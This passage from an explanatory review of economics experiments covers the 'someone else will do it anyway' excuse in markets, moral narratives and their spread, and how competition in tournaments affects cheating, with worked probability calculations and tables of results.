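In the unlimited market, one buyer and one seller without scruples could have made all 15 trades, so the high volume of trade does not by itself show that most people behaved differently. The least scrupulous traders determine how much harm such a market does, because the others can no longer limit it by staying out. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection. Similarly, in the Bonn groups, one selfish member was enough to kill all the mice.

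Removing the few people who cause most of the harm should help if selection is responsible, but others will take over if people trade because they feel replaceable.

A rough calculation suggests that selection alone would not have been enough. Suppose 9% of people would accept 20 cents, as they did when deciding alone. The chance that at least one of five buyers is willing is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

The chance is the same for sellers, so both sides would have a willing trader in only about 14% of markets (0.38 × 0.38). This probably understates the role of selection, because people who had already cancelled several donations demanded less to cancel another. But the actual markets almost always reached the last trade.

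The traders' earlier choices also count against selection as the main cause. Ziegler and colleagues divided each group by how much its members had demanded in exchange for a donation before the market opened. In the unlimited markets, 94% of the less scrupulous half and 72% of the more scrupulous half tried to make a 20-cent trade. Most people who had turned down more than the €1.50 a donation was worth also tried to trade, although their earlier refusals suggest that they disliked taking part. They could have taken the money, donated €1.50 themselves and kept the rest.

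For a more direct test, Ziegler and colleagues formed new unlimited markets from people with similar morals. They ranked participants by how scrupulous their earlier choices had been and put the middle half together. Other markets contained only people from the most and least scrupulous quarters. The researchers told participants how the groups were formed.

The similar groups made 99.8% of the possible trades, and the mixed groups made every one. Only about 9% of people would accept 20 cents when alone, so removing the least scrupulous quarter should have removed nearly all of them. The people who remained traded anyway, so the selfish outcome did not depend on unusually selfish members. But because both kinds of group made nearly every possible trade, the comparison cannot show how much selection adds in markets where a trader who refuses is less likely to be replaced.

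### What traders expected of one another

If traders were relying on the excuse that someone else would trade anyway, those who expected more competitors should have traded more. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues ran further markets in which they paused trading before certain late trades and asked each participant to predict how many of the nine others would try to make the next trade. A correct prediction earned €1.50.

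By the tenth trade, people in unlimited markets expected more competitors than people in three-unit markets did, and there were in fact more. For each additional competitor a participant expected, their chance of trying to trade was 6.9 percentage points higher in the unlimited market and 5.3 points higher in the three-unit market. Another 41 people who watched the same screens without trading made similar guesses, so the traders do not seem to have exaggerated the competition to excuse themselves.

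Participants also estimated the chance that the next trade depended on their own behaviour, which is the p of the decision rule and the belief on which the excuse rests. These estimates were unrelated to how many competitors they expected, and did not predict trading in the way those expectations did. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the question was too demanding for people who were busy trading. This is plausible, since participants in the Bonn charity experiment also had trouble turning accurate beliefs about others into a probability. Even so, the study lacks clear evidence that traders consciously thought about their own influence.

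In 2023, the researchers changed people's expectations directly. They recruited 200 participants for unlimited markets and, just before the first 20-cent trade, showed them how many people had tried to make that trade in an earlier session. Participants in one set of markets saw that an average of 8.5 traders had tried, while those in the other set saw that nobody had. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers said in the instructions that the earlier session might have had a different limit on trading.

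The information lowered the average number of competitors people expected, from 7.3 to 3.6. Among those whose turn it was to make the first offers, the share who tried to trade fell from 70% to 44%. Because the researchers chose who saw which session, this is much better evidence that expectations affect behaviour than a correlation would be. The effect weakened later, as participants saw trade continue in their own market.

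It may seem odd that the difference was so large when even the more pessimistic group expected several competitors. But with only about ten cents to gain, a small chance of preventing the harm can be enough to change someone's mind. Suppose a buyer expects 3.6 of the nine others to try, and thinks each is equally likely to do so independently. Each of the other four buyers then has a 40% chance of trying, and the chance that none does is

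0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

If a seller is willing, the buyer's refusal has about a 13% chance of saving the donation. If she values the donation at €1.42, that chance is worth about 18 cents to her, more than her likely profit. If she expects 7.3 competitors instead, the chance is about one in 700 and worth a fraction of a cent. So the replacement excuse can explain a large response even when p changes only modestly.

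Imitation could also explain it. A person who learns that 8.5 traders pursued a 20-cent profit may conclude that such behaviour is normal, without considering whether her own refusal would help. The three-unit market gives some support to this explanation, because people who expected more competitors tended to trade more there too, even though a trader who withdrew three units from a busy market would reduce the total harm. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling people that many others had traded in a market where each person's refusal still saved a donation.

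### The norm held while compliance fell

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the norm itself had eroded or only people's compliance with it. After all the trading was over, they asked participants to rate how appropriate others would find it to cancel a donation for €1.

Participants rated cancelling a donation through a trade as slightly less inappropriate than making the same choice alone, but their average rating was still no better than "somewhat socially inappropriate". The ratings did not differ detectably among the three versions of the market, even though the share of possible trades that people made was about 21 percentage points higher in the unlimited market than in the three-unit market.

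This result is more persuasive because participants gave their ratings after trading. People who had just cancelled donations had a reason to describe doing so as acceptable, but those who had traded without limit condemned it about as much as the others. The example they rated involved a profit of €1, whereas traders at the end of a period were competing for about ten cents each. People would presumably judge cancelling a donation for that amount more harshly. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness in the market had almost brought them to tears.

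The norm did affect these participants, since they demanded substantial sums to cancel a donation when alone. But it seems to have deterred them more from causing harm themselves than from joining in it, much as in the Bonn charity groups whose members chose in turn.

### Why the norm did not protect UNICEF

Bartling and Özdemir found no clear effect of adding replacements in Zurich when people condemned the selfish act, but the effect was very large in Amsterdam even though people condemned the act there too. This is possibly because the Amsterdam norm was milder. About 18% of participants did not call cancelling a donation inappropriate, and many of the rest may have considered it only a small wrong. But a mild norm cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the same people followed it when they were alone.

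The small size of the reward makes the conflict harder to resolve. If a norm works by raising k, it should protect best against small temptations, but the Amsterdam traders gave in for ten cents. This counts against the idea that people generally stop considering outcomes once they share a clear norm.

The number of replacements offers a better explanation. Bartling and Özdemir's participants had at most two replacements. If each replacement has a 50% chance of acting selfishly, refusing still has a 25% chance of preventing the harm. With four replacements, as in Amsterdam, the chance is about 6%. The Amsterdam traders also had less need to guess what others would do. They had watched twelve trades go through before the first 20-cent trade came up, and by later periods they had already seen the market run to its end.

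The experiment with earlier sessions supports this explanation, because trading fell when participants expected fewer competitors, even though the rules and the donation stayed the same. The pace of the market may also have encouraged people to think about winning trades instead of about vaccines, but traders in the three-unit market worked at the same pace and traded much less. The Zurich results do not rule out a moderate effect, so the conflict may come partly from how strongly people have stated those results.

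An experiment that varied only the number of replacement buyers would help. *If I don't buy it, someone else will* describes one that Miguel Abellán, an economist at Leuphana University Lüneburg, designed for February 2024. One, two or four buyers enter a market in turn, and a later buyer can buy a harmful product only if the earlier ones have declined it. In June 2026, Abellán's publication list at the university included no results from the experiment.

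### After the market closed

The mouse experiment could not show whether any erosion lasts. Ziegler and colleagues took a step towards measuring this by giving everyone the same price lists before and after the main part of the experiment. The 2022 version of their paper reports the fall in the average amount people demanded per donation.

| Main part of the experiment | Fall in the sum demanded |
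|---|---|
| More price lists | 6.5 cents |
| One-unit market | 9.5 cents |
| Three-unit market | 19.8 cents |
| Unlimited market | 20.5 cents |

The fall among people who had only filled in price lists could be due to chance. The drop after the larger markets was significantly bigger than after the one-unit market, so some of the change seems to have lasted after trading ended. But people filled in the second set of lists in the same session, and 20 cents is only about a seventh of what they had demanded at the start, so the result falls far short of showing that markets change people's character.

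Being replaceable does not explain this lasting effect, because the three-unit and unlimited markets produced almost the same drop. In both, people made many more trades than in the one-unit market. Participants may have got used to cancelling donations, or drawn conclusions about their peers from the trading they saw.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Ziegler and colleagues paid participants to estimate how much the typical person had demanded in exchange for a donation when deciding alone. Those who had been in the larger markets overestimated how selfish others were, while the rest were more accurate. The first group had seen people trade for tiny sums and apparently did not allow for how much the market had caused this behaviour. Such a mistake could spread the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because people who underestimate others' scruples will also overestimate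 how readily others would replace them.

### Rules that make refusing worthwhile

Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, will end the opioid crisis, because other companies can serve the same demand. They suggest that regulators limit how much each trader can sell, as in their three-unit market. The limits in that market still allowed 15 trades in total, the same number as in the unlimited market, but people left about a fifth of them unmade. Much of the benefit therefore came from people choosing not to trade once refusing could prevent harm.

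A cap on the market's total harm could prevent any single trader from reducing it. If a government issues a fixed number of pollution permits, a company that pollutes less frees a permit for another company, and total pollution stays the same. A tax on each unit of harm avoids this problem because it does not fix the total.

How far these lessons apply depends on how completely other traders replace one who refuses. The Amsterdam researchers made replacement perfect by giving every trader the same costs and values at each point. In most real markets, the remaining suppliers have higher costs or limited capacity, so when one withdraws, prices rise a little, customers buy somewhat less, and part of the harm is prevented. The researchers also ran a market where costs and values differed between traders and replacement was about as limited as in the three-unit version. Morals eroded to roughly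 the same extent in both.

### Two consumers and a carbon price

If people behave worse when they are replaceable, they might want rules that restrain everyone. In the second chapter of the dissertation *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, Holzmann (2026) tested this in an online market with 1,863 people from a sample designed to represent the German population. The market had two products, each of which earned its buyer €2 and cancelled a donation that would have offset 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

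Some participants had a market to themselves and could buy none, one or both of the products. The others shared a market in pairs, in which the second consumer could buy whatever the first had left. Participants in pairs decided what they would do as first and as second consumer before learning which they were.

Purchases averaged 0.92 products per market with one consumer and 1.58 with two. Emissions that the donations would otherwise have offset therefore rose from about 23 to 39 kilograms per market. The total rose mainly because the second consumer often bought what the first had left, so a person who held back prevented less harm than she would have alone. Being replaceable did not make people greedier, since those who went first bought about as much as people who had a market to themselves.

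Most participants expected this. About 90% thought that if they went first and bought nothing, the other person would buy at least one product. People who expected more replacement also bought more, which is consistent with the excuse, but people who wanted to buy may have assumed that others wanted to as well.

Holzmann suggests that a concern for fairness offset the excuse. Buying both products left the other consumer with nothing, and participants considered that less appropriate than buying both when alone in a market. Consistent with this, first movers were more likely to buy exactly one product and less likely to buy two. But the explanation also shows that the experiment changed two things at once. Sharing a market made people replaceable and gave them someone whose earnings they might want to protect. Traders in the much larger and faster Amsterdam markets may have found it easier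 to ignore their competitors.

Participants then voted in groups of 25 on a carbon price that would cut the profit on each product from €2 to €1. They voted separately on three uses of the revenue: adding it to the state budget, sharing it among the group, or spending it on climate projects. When the revenue went to the state, 40% of people who had a market to themselves supported the price, and support was about five percentage points lower among people in shared markets. Holzmann had predicted more support in shared markets, since people's own restraint achieved less there. A majority supported the price for the other two uses, with no significant difference between the two kinds of market.

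The five-point drop is fairly weak evidence. The simple difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, and it becomes significant only after Holzmann adjusts for how many mistakes people made on comprehension questions about the rules. People in shared markets made more mistakes because their rules were more complicated, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort a comparison. The effects under the three uses of revenue also do not differ significantly from one another, so the data do not establish that sharing a market lowers support only when the state keeps the money.

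Holzmann attributes the effect to people not wanting to price others out of the market. Participants who expected the carbon price to reduce purchases sharply were less likely to support it when the revenue went to the state, and people in shared markets expected larger reductions. But accounting for these expectations shrinks the five-point effect only slightly, so most of it remains unexplained.

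Ziegler and colleagues expected that people who disapprove of what happens in their own market might support measures that make refusing effective again. Holzmann's vote on a carbon price does not test this directly, because the price makes buying less attractive but does not stop a second consumer from buying what the first one leaves. A vote on limiting each person to one product would be a closer test, and the limit would also protect the other consumer's share.

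## Excuses and moral narratives put into words

In the experiments described so far, the rules made people more or less replaceable, and participants had to think of the replacement excuse themselves. In everyday life, people also hear excuses from others. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested whether reading an excuse makes people choose more harmful products. The replacement excuse had a modest effect, and an excuse about avoiding waste had a larger one. In a later analysis, they couldn't distinguish the effect of the replacement excuse from that of a few neutral facts.

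### Two excuses for taking a flight

The 2025 paper was a preliminary draft with 2,369 German participants. The final version, the first chapter of Holzmann's 2026 dissertation, includes 2,408 people from the same survey. Participants made three choices between a cheaper product and a cleaner one. A flight from Munich to Paris cost €85 and emitted 180 kilograms of CO2, while the train cost €110 and emitted 24 kilograms. The other choices were between an ordinary T-shirt for €10 and an organic one for €13, and between New Zealand apples at €3.75 a kilogram and German apples at €4.50.

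The purchases were imaginary, but for one participant in five, the researchers carried out one of the three choices. If that choice was the flight, the participant received the €25 price difference. If it was the train, the researchers paid the climate organisation atmosfair to cut emissions by 156 kilograms, the difference between the two journeys.

Danzer and Holzmann randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read nothing further. Another read that tickets for both the plane and the train were still available, that both would run in any case, and that other people faced the same decision. The other two groups each read these facts plus one excuse. The replacement excuse was that the plane would fly anyway and "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". The waste excuse was that the plane was not yet full and "if you don't take the flight, a seat might remain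 empty". For the apples, the waste excuse was that "they might be thrown away".

Neither excuse applied to the real consequences. Nobody else could take the €25 if the participant turned it down, so if the researchers carried out her choice, it alone determined whether atmosfair got the money (p = 1 in the decision rule). But each choice had only a one-in-fifteen chance of being carried out, so participants may have been thinking mainly about the imaginary trip, where the excuses were at least relevant.

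### Barely distinguishable from the facts

The table shows how many people chose the cheaper, dirtier product after reading nothing, and how many percentage points each text added.

| Product | After reading nothing | Neutral facts | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T-shirt | 36.3% | +4.6 | +7.2 | +12.2 |
| New Zealand apples | 22.5% | −0.8 | +1.9 | +8.2 |
| Flight | 29.5% | +3.6 | +6.7 | +12.4 |

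In the draft, Danzer and Holzmann estimated that the replacement excuse increased flights by 5.5 points and the waste excuse by 12.1. The neutral facts had no significant effect, so they concluded that both excuses worked. But they hadn't yet compared the replacement excuse directly with the facts. When they did so for the final version, the excuse added only about three points to the effect of the facts for each product, which could easily be due to chance. The waste excuse added between 7.6 and 9 points, too much to be explained by chance.

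The replacement excuse may therefore work as information rather than justification. Someone who learns that the plane will fly anyway may lower her estimate of p, the chance that refusing prevents the harm, without feeling any better about flying. A justification would instead lower k, how bad she feels about taking part.

The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, though. The neutral facts included nearly everything needed to make the excuse, and a participant who wanted the money could have worked out the rest. The data also don't rule out that the excuse had a moderate additional effect on flights, of up to about 8 points.

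Comparisons with the group that read nothing call for caution for another reason. In the draft's figures, 44% of that group had a school-leaving certificate at A level, compared with 35% of those who read the replacement excuse. Reading an excuse can't change someone's schooling, so this difference arose by chance. The group that read nothing also had fewer supporters of the AfD, a party that opposes climate policy. That group may already have been more inclined to choose clean products, which would make the effects of all three texts look larger than they were.

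In the draft, Danzer and Holzmann adjusted for schooling, party support and climate views, which may be why the replacement excuse had a smaller effect there. They dropped the political and climate questions from the final analysis because participants had answered them after reading the excuses, which might have influenced their answers. That is a sound reason, but dropping the questions leaves a possible imbalance between the groups uncorrected. The comparison between the waste excuse and the neutral facts is more reliable because those two groups had more similar schooling.

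### Why waste may be the better excuse

Danzer and Holzmann suggest that people use the replacement excuse to defend themselves, on the grounds that others would do the same, and the waste excuse to defend the act itself. In the decision rule, the waste excuse may therefore lower k as well as p, because taking part then has something good about it.

The waste excuse also fits the facts better. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) found that people can change others' beliefs by offering an explanation of facts they both know, and that how persuasive the explanation is depends largely on how well it fits those facts. Participants in the German survey had read that tickets were still available. If the plane has free seats, another passenger can fly whether or not the participant does, so a seat she gives up is more likely to stay empty than to make room for someone else. This better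 fit may explain why the waste excuse worked better, but nobody has tested it.

A weakness of the argument about waste is that it also supports the cleaner product. The train will run anyway, perhaps with an empty seat, and the organic shirt already exists. Danzer and Holzmann acknowledge this, but they did not test whether pointing it out would weaken the excuse.

Both excuses also ignore the effect of today's purchases on what companies supply later. Suppose an airline cancels a 150-seat flight each time demand falls by 150 passengers. One person's decision not to fly has only about a 1-in-150 chance of causing a cancellation, but a cancellation would prevent the whole flight's emissions. On average, staying at home therefore prevents one passenger's share of those emissions, so a traveller is wrong to treat the expected benefit as zero, even though the decision will almost certainly change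 nothing.

### Beliefs, approval and moral cost

Participants then answered questions about what others would do and approve of. People who had read nothing thought that 50% of participants would choose the flight, far more than actually did. Those who had read the replacement excuse gave estimates 3.4 percentage points higher, and those who had read the waste excuse gave estimates 5.8 percentage points higher.

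Danzer and Holzmann had expected the waste excuse to lower the estimate, since a seat stays empty only if other people don't want it. They suggest that participants exaggerated others' selfishness to justify their own. But participants gave their estimates after choosing, as in the Bonn groups, and may instead have assumed that other people were like them.

Participants also rated how socially appropriate each choice was, from −2 to 2. The average rating for flying was −0.24 among people who had read nothing. The neutral facts raised it by 0.18, slightly more than either excuse did, so the excuses seem to have added nothing to approval of flying. The waste excuse lowered approval of taking the train by 0.16. The norm therefore shifted slightly in the German survey, whereas people in the Amsterdam markets traded more without changing their view of what was appropriate.

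The researchers measured moral reluctance by asking how much cheaper the flight would have to be before participants chose it over the train. Those who had read nothing switched at an average difference of about €44. The waste excuse lowered this by nearly €5 and the replacement excuse by about €3, though the replacement excuse again did not have a clearly larger effect than the facts. Only the waste excuse had a detectable effect for shirts (about 40 cents) and apples (about 20 cents).

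Danzer and Holzmann see this as evidence that excuses reduce moral costs, which Ziegler and colleagues had assumed were constant. However, people may have switched sooner only because they thought their refusal mattered less. These answers also had no financial consequences, unlike the original choices.

### A failed correction

One to two weeks later, 1,934 of the participants faced the same choices again, with no excuse to read and no money at stake. Those who had originally read the waste excuse were still 12 points more likely to choose the flight and about 8 points more likely to choose the New Zealand apples. The effect on shirts was no longer clear, and the replacement excuse had no significant effect on any product. An excuse of a sentence or two thus seemed to affect choices for at least a week, although participants may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

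Participants overestimated how many others would choose the dirtier products, by 11 points for shirts, 18 for flights and 23 for apples. Danzer and Holzmann therefore told half of them the true figures for their group, hoping this would encourage cleaner choices. The information had no significant overall effect.

The correction may still have helped. Among people who had read the waste excuse, those who saw the true figures chose the flight about 6 points less often than those who did not. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

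The correction raised people's willingness to heat their homes less by under 2 points among those who had read either excuse, but lowered it by almost 12 points among those who had read neither. Danzer and Holzmann report that the correction partly offset the excuses' effect on intentions like this one, but the drop in the second group accounts for most of the apparent offset. Perhaps that group felt less need to make an effort once they learned that others were already behaving well. Similarly, Campos-Mercade found that people in Hamburg were less likely to pay for a good deed if they expected someone else to do it.

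The correction also showed participants only what others had chosen, and didn't explain what was wrong with the excuse about the empty seat. An argument like this may be harder to undo than a mistaken number. In online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs, while false stories continued to have a substantial one. The comparison is only approximate, because the waste excuse is misleading but not exactly false.

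Explaining an argument's flaws might not be enough to protect people from it. In an earlier version of their study of financial advice, Barron and Fries tried several ways of protecting investors from advisers' persuasive explanations and concluded that this is difficult.

### How excuses spread

In the German survey, the researchers gave participants the excuse. *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Persuasion* (Bénabou, Falk and Tirole, 2020), a later version of *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning*, develops a theory of how excuses pass from person to person. Falk also ran the mouse experiment. In the theory, a moral narrative is any argument that can change someone's view of the trade-off between private gain and social harm. Some narratives excuse selfish behaviour, while others stress people's responsibility for the consequences.

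In the model, people care about the good they do and about appearing moral. Let e be the social benefit a person expects from acting well, on a scale from 0 to 1. A moral person acts well only if e is above a threshold e*, given by

v e* = c − μ(v − v̄)

Here v is how much she cares about the benefit, v̄ is how much the average person cares, c is what acting well costs her, and μ is the importance of her image. Suppose v = 10, v̄ = 5, c = 6 and μ = 0.4. Then 10e* = 6 − 2, so the threshold e* is 0.4. If an excuse lowers her estimate of the benefit from 0.5 to 0.3, she stops acting well. Her reputation does not suffer among people who accept the excuse, because they think a moral person would have done the same.

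Bénabou and colleagues include "if I don't do it, someone else will" among excuses that deny responsibility, alongside "we just followed orders". They say people who use it underestimate their own influence. But people can act selfishly without making that mistake. In the charity experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech, participants greatly overestimated their influence, and many still took the money.

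Bénabou and colleagues study how narratives spread by imagining a chain of people, each of whom sees what the previous person did and may hear an argument from them. Only some people in the chain face a moral choice. Someone who has acted selfishly wants to share her excuse to protect her reputation, but if she cares about the harm, she also has a reason to keep quiet, because the next person may use the excuse and pass it on. People who face no choice don't need an excuse, so they don't repeat it.

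Suppose that the wish to protect one's reputation wins, as it does in the cases Bénabou and colleagues concentrate on. Let λ be the chance that a person who faces the choice is followed by another who does. The excuse then reaches, on average,

λ + λ² + λ³ + … = λ/(1 − λ)

further people who might use it. If λ is 0.5, it reaches one. If λ is 0.9, because people mostly talk to others in the same position, it reaches nine. The theory therefore predicts more selfish behaviour where people who profit from a harm mainly talk to one another.

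Arguments that stress responsibility spread differently from excuses. Someone who passes one on can no longer plead ignorance and will look bad if she then acts selfishly, but she may persuade the next person to act well and repeat the argument. People who face no such choice themselves have nothing to lose by spreading it. The more readily others will pass the argument on, the more good a person does by sharing it. An excuse does more harm when others readily repeat it, so a moral person becomes more reluctant to share it.

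The number of excuses people share is a poor guide to their group's morals. In the model, when people expect one another to act well, they share only excuses, because good conduct needs no explanation. When selfishness is normal, they also share arguments for responsibility, which compete with the excuses.

Bénabou and colleagues also consider moral commands that come without a reason, such as "do not lie". A command that never relied on consequences is harder to undermine with an argument about them. But people obey such commands only if they trust whoever issues them, and fixed rules are poorly suited to unusual situations.

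### Casting doubt to protect a reputation

*Persuasion, justification and the communication of social impact* (Foerster and van der Weele, 2018) presents a theory and an Amsterdam experiment about people who play down how much good an action does. Like the replacement excuse, this makes refusing to help seem less serious, but it does so by reducing the apparent benefit of helping rather than the person's apparent influence over it.

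The 228 participants were paired as sender and receiver. Each could keep €10 or choose a donation with a 50% chance of being effective. If it was effective, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people in East Africa, received €15 and the donor kept €5. If it was not, neither the charity nor the donor got anything.

The sender first drew a green card, which meant that the donation was probably effective, or a red one, which meant that it probably wasn't. The card was right two times out of three. She then showed the receiver a green or red card, which did not have to match the one she had drawn. If she had drawn green, donating brought the charity an expected €10 and cost the donor €6.67. If she had drawn red, it brought the charity an expected €5 and cost the donor €8.33.

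In half the sessions, nobody else saw what the sender chose. In the other half, she told the receiver after each round, and at the end she stood up and announced her card and her choice from one round to the whole room.

| Card the sender drew | Showed green when her choice was private | Showed green when her choice was public |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 79% |
| Red | 22% | 13% |

About half the senders were always honest. When choices were private, the others mostly exaggerated the benefit, and more than half of those who exaggerated never donated themselves after doing so. Making choices public reduced exaggeration and led more people to understate the benefit. After showing a green card, senders donated 64% of the time in public and 42% in private, which supports the theory that showing green pressured them to give.

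Kirchler and colleagues found that exposure made people deciding alone more scrupulous. But Foerster and van der Weele's results suggest that people who expect others to judge them also have a reason to cast doubt on the good they could do. Their doubts can influence others, since receivers were about 40 points less likely to donate after seeing a red card.

The evidence that this cost the charity money is weaker. When donations were effective, receivers gave about 4 percentage points less often in the public sessions, but that could be due to chance. Foerster and van der Weele nevertheless wrote in the working paper's abstract that the change in messages reduced giving among receivers. The abstract of the published version, *Casting Doubt* (2021), includes only the better-supported finding that people report a high benefit less often when their image is at stake.

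### When an excuse changes nothing

Excuses don't always make people more selfish. In laboratory and online experiments with more than 1,500 participants, Hillenbrand and Verrina (2022, *The asymmetric effect of narratives on prosocial behavior*) gave people stories in favour of either a generous or a selfish action. Both kinds of story changed how people saw the actions. Stories in favour of generosity made people more generous, but stories in favour of selfishness did not make them more selfish on average, and may have made them slightly more generous.

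Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that acting on a selfish story makes people look easily influenced, which they want to avoid. If so, an excuse may work better when people think of it themselves than when someone gives it to them. That could also help explain why the replacement excuse added so little to the neutral facts in the German survey. It doesn't explain why the waste excuse worked, since participants were given that one too.

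An average can also stay the same because people react in opposite ways. In an earlier version, *The differential effect of narratives on prosocial behavior* (2018), Hillenbrand and Verrina reported that selfish stories made generous people give less and selfish people give more. In the German survey, Danzer and Holzmann used standard methods and found no systematic pattern in who responded to the texts. A machine-learning method gave more consistent results. The most important predictors were people's beliefs about others' choices, their age and their moral costs. Danzer and Holzmann treat these results as exploratory.

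## Cheating in tournaments as competition gets stronger

Competition can also tempt people without giving them an excuse. In a tournament, pay depends on doing better than others, so a small lie about one's own performance can win a prize. The victim is usually the rival who would otherwise have won it, whereas the victims in the market experiments were outsiders, such as patients and children. Without a rival, the lie harms only whoever pays for the reported results.

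In the decision rule, being replaceable lowers p, the chance that refusing prevents the harm, while a tournament mainly raises m, the money to be gained. When two people compete for one prize, a lie by one directly reduces the other's chance of winning, and nobody else would have told it in her place. If cheating increases with the prize, people may still object to lying as much as before but cheat more because they stand to gain more money.

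### How researchers measure cheating

In most of these experiments, people do a short task and report their own score, which they can inflate without getting caught. Researchers compare a tournament with a piece rate, which is a fixed payment for each point reported.

Some experiments keep evidence of what each person did. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007), in *Does competition enhance performance or cheating*, had students solve mazes on computers that secretly took a screenshot at every mouse click. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, collected worksheets in a closed box and compared them with the reported scores after everyone had left.

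A private die roll leaves no evidence, so researchers can estimate only how many people in a group lied. In *Lying in competitive environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2024), a roll of one to four counted as LOW and a five or six as HIGH. A third of honest people should report HIGH. If half of a large group does so, about a quarter of those who rolled LOW must have lied:

(0.50 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

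These experiments generally don't penalize cheating. Real contests usually do, though the penalty may miss some of the people responsible. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) studies contests in which a coach or manager benefits from cheating and can influence it, but only the contestant faces punishment. It examines what happens when the coach or manager shares the liability.

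### What one false point is worth

In an experiment by Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, participants rolled a die 24 times and earned 0, 1 or 2 points for each roll, with equal probability. An honest total averages 24 points. When two honest people compete for the higher total, each has a 50% chance of winning. One false point raises the liar's chance to about 57%, so its value is

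gain = 0.07 × (winner's prize − loser's prize)

A false point adds less to a player's chance of winning when the race is uneven. If her rival has already added eight false points, her chance is only about 8%, and adding one of her own raises it to about 11%. The table applies these figures to three invented prize gaps.

| Gap between the prizes | One false point in an even race | One false point against a rival who added eight |
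|---|---|---|
| €2 | 14 cents | 6 cents |
| €10 | 70 cents | 30 cents |
| €20 | €1.40 | 60 cents |

Someone who needs at least 50 cents to tell a lie of this size would stay honest if the gap were €2. If it were €10, she would lie in an even race but would not add even a single point against the cheat. If it were €20, she would lie in both cases.

A piece rate has neither of these features, since each false point earns the same amount whatever anyone else does. A tournament therefore usually differs from a piece rate in the financial reward for lying as well as in the presence of a rival.

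### Larger prizes and fewer winners

*Honesty in tournaments* (Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2014) had pairs compete on a die roll and found that people were more honest when the prize gap was small, as this arithmetic implies. Dato and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which sabotage also increased with the gap.

Cartwright and Menezes (2014), in *Cheating to win*, developed a model of misreporting at work which predicts that cheating is most common at intermediate levels of competition, and that few people cheat when competition is weak or very strong. Their experiment supported this prediction.

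A simple calculation shows one way such a peak can arise. Suppose six people report HIGH or LOW. Prizes go first to those who report HIGH, and a random draw decides between people with the same report. Each of the other five reports HIGH half the time. The second column shows how much someone who rolled LOW improves her chance of winning by reporting HIGH. The other columns show her expected gain from lying, first if every prize is £1 and then if the winners share £6.

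| Prizes | Increase in chance of winning | Value if each prize is £1 | Value if winners share £6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 points | 32p | 39p |
| 4 | 58 points | 58p | 88p |
| 3 | 69 points | 69p | £1.38 |
| 2 | 58 points | 58p | £1.75 |
| 1 | 32 points | 32p | £1.94 |

Lying is unlikely to change whether someone wins when there are five prizes, because an honest person will probably win anyway, or when there is only one, because even a liar will probably lose. If each prize stays at £1, lying therefore pays best when half the contestants win. But if a sole winner would take all the money, the reward for lying grows steadily as winners become fewer. A peak in cheating at moderate competition is therefore compatible with a steady rise, and which one occurs may depend on whether the prize grows as the contest gets harder to win.

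Experiments with different numbers of rivals have had mixed results. Faravelli and colleagues found much more cheating in a two-person tournament than under a piece rate. Dato and colleagues report that Belot and Schröder (2013) found more cheating with four contestants and a prize of €50. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer found no clear overall increase with six contestants. Dato and colleagues suggest that a one-in-six chance of being paid made cheating seem less worthwhile. However, none of these studies changed the number of rivals while keeping the task and prize the same.

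### Weak players and close races

In Schwieren and Weichselbaumer's experiment, 65 students in Barcelona spent half an hour working on the mazes. Under the piece rate, they earned 30 cents for each maze they claimed to have solved. In the tournament, whoever claimed the most mazes in each group of six earned €1.80 per maze, and the others earned nothing for theirs. Students could overstate their total, use a button that solved the maze automatically, or cheat in other ways.

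Under the piece rate, 37.5% of participants cheated, compared with 42.4% in the tournament. With so few participants, the true effect of the tournament could be anything from a fall in cheating of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 29, so the result is not good evidence that competition had no effect.

The researchers also divided participants by how many mazes they had actually solved. Among weaker players, cheating rose from 4 of 14 under the piece rate to 10 of 17 in the tournament. Among stronger players, it fell from 8 of 18 to 4 of 16, though that drop could easily be due to chance. Women cheated more in the tournament than under the piece rate and men did not, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for performance.

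Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that weaker players cheated to save face or to keep a chance of winning. But they measured ability during the same half hour in which people could cheat. Someone who planned to invent results had less reason to work, so she may have counted as a weak player because she cheated. Testing ability separately beforehand would have avoided this problem.

Dato and colleagues do not expect cheating to be limited to weak players in other settings. Abilities in their groups varied widely, so the best players faced little competition. In elite sport, rivals are often so close in ability that a small advantage decides the winner. They cite a consistent result from a 2023 study by Necker and Paetzel, in which strong performers lied more after learning that their opponents were also strong.

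Losing may affect how honest people are afterwards. The Conversation's *Does competition make us less moral* describes an experiment, part of a 45-team project, in which pairs played a number-guessing game and then took an honesty test individually. Competition reduced honesty by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, close to the project's pooled estimate, but the effect in this experiment alone was not statistically significant. Only the losers became less honest, by about a third of a standard deviation. This finding was exploratory, and Benistant and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schurr and Ritov whose title states that winning predicts dishonesty.

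### Keeping the money constant

Dato and colleagues designed a contest to test whether competition affects honesty apart from the prize. They kept the reward for lying the same whatever the rival reported. Two people each reported LOW or HIGH. The higher report won £1.20, the other person got 20p, and a coin toss decided ties. Reporting HIGH instead of LOW raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100% if the rival reported LOW, and from zero to 50% if the rival reported HIGH. A lie was therefore worth 50p on average in either case.

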